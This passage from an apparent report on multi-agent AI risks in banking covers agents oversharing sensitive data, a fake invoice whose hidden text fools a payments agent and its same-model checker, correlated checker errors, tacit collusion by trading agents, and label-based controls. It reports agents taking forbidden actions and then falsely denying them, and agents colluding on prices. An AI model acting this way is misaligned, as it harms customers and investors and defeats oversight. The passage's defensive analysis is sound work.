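Northmere's merger summary is invented, but experiments suggest that agents often pass on more information than they need to. El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) tested this in *AgentLeak* with 1,000 scenarios, a quarter of them financial tasks such as money-laundering checks and credit decisions. In a typical scenario, the agents had access to 29 sensitive facts and needed only three. Five models handled each scenario twice, once as a single agent and once as a coordinator working with a second agent.

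Dividing the work between two agents reduced the share of runs whose final answer contained an unnecessary sensitive fact from 43.2% to 27.2%. But the messages between the agents leaked such facts in 68.8% of runs, and their shared memory did in 46.7%. In 44.9% of the financial runs, a message or the shared memory leaked even though the final answer was clean, so a bank that checked only what customers saw would have missed those leaks.

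The agents leaked information in their messages at about the same rate with and without an attacker, so they didn't have to be tricked. But El Yagoubi and colleagues count any unnecessary fact shared as a leak, even between two agents that work for the same organisation. Inside a bank, most such leaks would be untidy rather than illegal, though even one can matter at an information barrier. The tests used old models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so newer models may share less.

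Common defences did little for the internal channels. The table gives the leak rates in a smaller set of scenarios without attackers:

| Defence | Final answer | Messages and memory |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 31% |
| An instruction to protect privacy | 19% | 29% |
| A filter on the final answer | 1% | 31% |

In a separate test of 120 scenarios, a filter on messages and memory cut internal leaks from 31.5% to 2.4%. With the filter, the agents completed 73.9% of their tasks instead of 78.6%, mostly because it also removed facts that the second agent needed. If Northmere saw a similar drop, staff would have to finish about five more jobs in every hundred.

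### The fake invoice

Northmere normally requires a person or a fixed program to check an agent's work. To save time, it lets a second agent approve payments under $5,000 to Northmere's own suppliers. The second agent has its own login but runs on the same model as the payments agent.

A cleaning company that Northmere already uses sends an invoice for $4,800 of work it never did, with hidden text claiming that the branch manager has confirmed the work. The payments agent reads the invoice and prepares the payment. The second agent reads the same invoice, finds the same confirmation and approves the payment. The payee is on file, the amount is under the limit and the audit trail shows two approvals, but in effect the bank has checked the payment only once.

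Ramasamy Seranthaiya (2026), an Amazon Web Services architect responding to the Financial Stability Board's consultation in a personal capacity, asks what independence means when an AI supervisor and the system it supervises come from the same vendor. Huyut's experiment gives part of an answer. In one of his five set-ups, a second copy of the model reviewed every message and every action that would change something, and could block any of them. Rule violations fell from 9.6% to 6.4% of cases, without the agents refusing legitimate requests more often.

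The benefit depended on the type of mistake. With the reviewer, the share of disputed payments that the agents handled correctly rose from 69% to 88%. For requests to cancel a loan within 14 days, the share stayed at 67%, probably because both copies miscounted the days in the same way. A few lines of ordinary code could count them correctly. The experiment included no planted documents, and a shared weakness could matter more when someone is exploiting it.

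Using a different company's model for the checker seems an obvious improvement, but several studies suggest that it may achieve less than a bank would hope:

- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. The average correlation was 0.77, where 1 would mean that the errors rose and fell together perfectly. The usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.
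- *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%.
- *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more similar errors. A bank that upgraded both its maker and its checker might therefore get fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them in common.

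None of these studies tested fake invoices, so Northmere would have to measure the overlap itself, as it would for an agent and its monitor. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that would suit this:

overlap = cases where both models give the same wrong answer ÷ cases where at least one is wrong

Suppose Northmere tests two models on 500 fake invoices and each one approves 50. If their errors were independent, they would approve about five of the same invoices, and the overlap, as a share of all the invoices either model approved, would be around 5% (5 ÷ 95). If they approved 40 of the same invoices, the overlap would be 67% (40 ÷ 60), and the second model would add little.

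A second model also adds a second contract and another system to test after every update. Checking also costs money, since even Huyut's same-model reviewer raised the text the models had to process to about 1.8 times its previous level. As with monitors, Northmere would probably gain more by giving the checker different evidence, such as a purchase order and the branch manager's own record of the cleaning.

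### Trading agents that coordinate without instructions

Trading agents can also cause harm together without exchanging secrets or sharing a document. Two traders collude when they agree to keep prices favourable to themselves. In tacit collusion, they reach a similar result without an agreement, because each learns that competing less is more profitable.

*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a review of trading research, describes a 2025 study by Dou and colleagues in which algorithms learned by trial and error. The algorithms had private information about an asset's value. They learned to under-react to that information and kept their profits higher than competition would allow, without any agreement, communication or intent.

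Trading agents can profit by under-reacting to information. Suppose two agents learn that a share priced at $50 is worth $60. If both buy heavily, the price quickly approaches $60 and neither makes much, but if both buy slowly, each can get more shares at a low price. Other investors lose because they sell at prices that don't yet reflect the information.

Dou and colleagues identified two ways this can happen, and blocking communication between agents would prevent neither. In the first, when one algorithm trades aggressively, the others do the same and wipe out its profit, so it learns to trade less aggressively. This happens only when prices aren't too efficient and the traders' information advantage isn't too large. In the second, the algorithms share a learning bias that leads them to make the same profitable mistake, even in efficient markets.

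*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) simulated a market in which every buyer and seller was a language model that could trade one lot per round. According to the review of trading research, collusion increased when the sellers could message each other. Pressure to make more profit led the sellers to collude sooner and more strongly. Mixing GPT-4.1 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet didn't always reduce collusion, which is another reason to doubt that using different models guarantees independent behaviour.

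Collusion is hard to detect because other causes can produce similar prices and profits. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found that markets of language models moved towards the competitive price less reliably than markets of people, so an odd price may only mean that the agents trade badly. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) warns that unusually high profits don't prove tacit collusion and recommends using several criteria.

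All of this evidence comes from simulations, so it doesn't show that banks' agents collude in real markets. The law on collusion is also less clear than the law on inside information. American antitrust law generally targets agreements between competitors, so coordination without an agreement may be legal even if it harms other investors. Northmere could still test its trading agent in a simulated market with copies of the agent. If one copy starts to trade more aggressively and the others punish it even though they lose money by doing so, the bank has a reason to investigate.

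### Labels that travel with the data

Northmere could have stopped the merger summary with information-flow control, which labels each piece of data and copies the label to anything made from that data. Sandhu applied ordered labels to Brewer and Nash's policy as early as 1992, in *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls*. CaMeL, described in the previous section, also labels values.

Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, use labels with two parts: who may read the data and how far the system trusts it. When an agent combines two sources, the result keeps only the readers that both allow and the lower of the two trust levels. If the orchestrator mixed merger papers with public market data, the calculation would be:

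{advisory team} ∩ {advisory team, trading desk} = {advisory team}

The trading agent then couldn't receive the summary, however the orchestrator worded it. The same labels would keep the compliance agent's note away from the customer-service agent. They would also mark the cleaning company's invoice as untrusted, so the bank could require other evidence before paying, but they can't show whether the invoice is false.

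Before each action, the software checks the label that the action would produce. This matters for tools that do two things at once, because a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it to a lawyer would otherwise send the email before the label changed.

The main drawback is over-blocking, because labels only get stricter. After the orchestrator reads the merger papers, everything it writes in that session counts as confidential, even a reminder to book a meeting room. To reduce this, APPA lets the agent create a temporary copy of itself to read the sensitive material. The copy can return a limited answer, such as a number or a choice from a fixed list, and the software then deletes the copy. Northmere's orchestrator already works with "finished", "waiting" or "refused", which would suit this well. However, even an answer from a list can reveal something or be false, so the bank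 has to decide which answers the copy may return.

Kravchenko and colleagues tested the design on 20 simulated corporate workflows with three recent models. The agents completed 88% to 90% of the jobs, and no attack succeeded in 600 runs. With the restrictions lifted, they completed 90% to 92.5%, but 30% to 39.5% of the attacks succeeded. When the researchers removed the temporary copies, one model completed 56.5% of its jobs. When they instead removed the software's suggestions about how to proceed after a refusal, that model completed 35%.

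These figures suggest that well-designed labels interfere little with agents' work, while simple ones can stop much of it. But the runs repeated the same 20 workflows, and the design comes from Archestra, a company that sells software for managing agents. The results also assume that every label and tool description is accurate. A bank with millions of old documents would have to label them or treat the unlabelled ones as restricted.

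### Separate memories and tests of whole workflows

Giving each department's agents a separate memory is simpler, and it would have kept the merger summary out of the trading agent's search results. But it also keeps useful knowledge from other departments' agents. If the compliance agent learned that a fraud ring was using a particular phone number, the customer-service agent might keep accepting it. Northmere could share such facts through a short list that staff approve.

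Separate memories alone don't prevent leaks. In the AgentLeak tests, every run that leaked through shared memory also leaked through a message or the final answer, so separating the memories without filtering the messages would not have stopped any run from leaking.

A bank can find many of these problems only by testing the agents together. For example, Northmere could put a distinctive false fact in a simulated merger file, run a normal day's work and check whether the fact reaches the trading agent. The check has to catch paraphrases as well as exact words, because paraphrases made up about 82% of the leaks that El Yagoubi and colleagues classified. Their full detection system still missed some leaks and raised some false alarms.

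The tester also needs the log of actions, because a violation can look like a correct refusal in the conversation. In 26% of the violations in Huyut's experiment, the agent took a forbidden action, such as cancelling a loan after the deadline, and then told the customer it had not done so.

Northmere would have to repeat the tests whenever it changed a model or the software around it. In Huyut's experiment, changing only the software moved one model's share of correct cases by as much as 11.5 percentage points. Rare leaks also take many runs to find. If a workflow leaks nothing in 50 independent runs, its true leak rate could still plausibly be almost 6%. It takes about 300 clean runs to be reasonably confident that the rate is below 1%.

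Five agents can hand work to each other in 20 ways (5 × 4), so testing every hand-off to that standard would take about 6,000 runs after each update, not counting longer chains. Northmere would do better to identify what must never happen, such as merger news reaching the trading desk, and test the routes that could lead to it. On risk ratings, Seranthaiya similarly argues that a chain of low-risk components can produce a high-risk action. Northmere should therefore rate the orchestrator by what the other four agents can do with the work it gives them.
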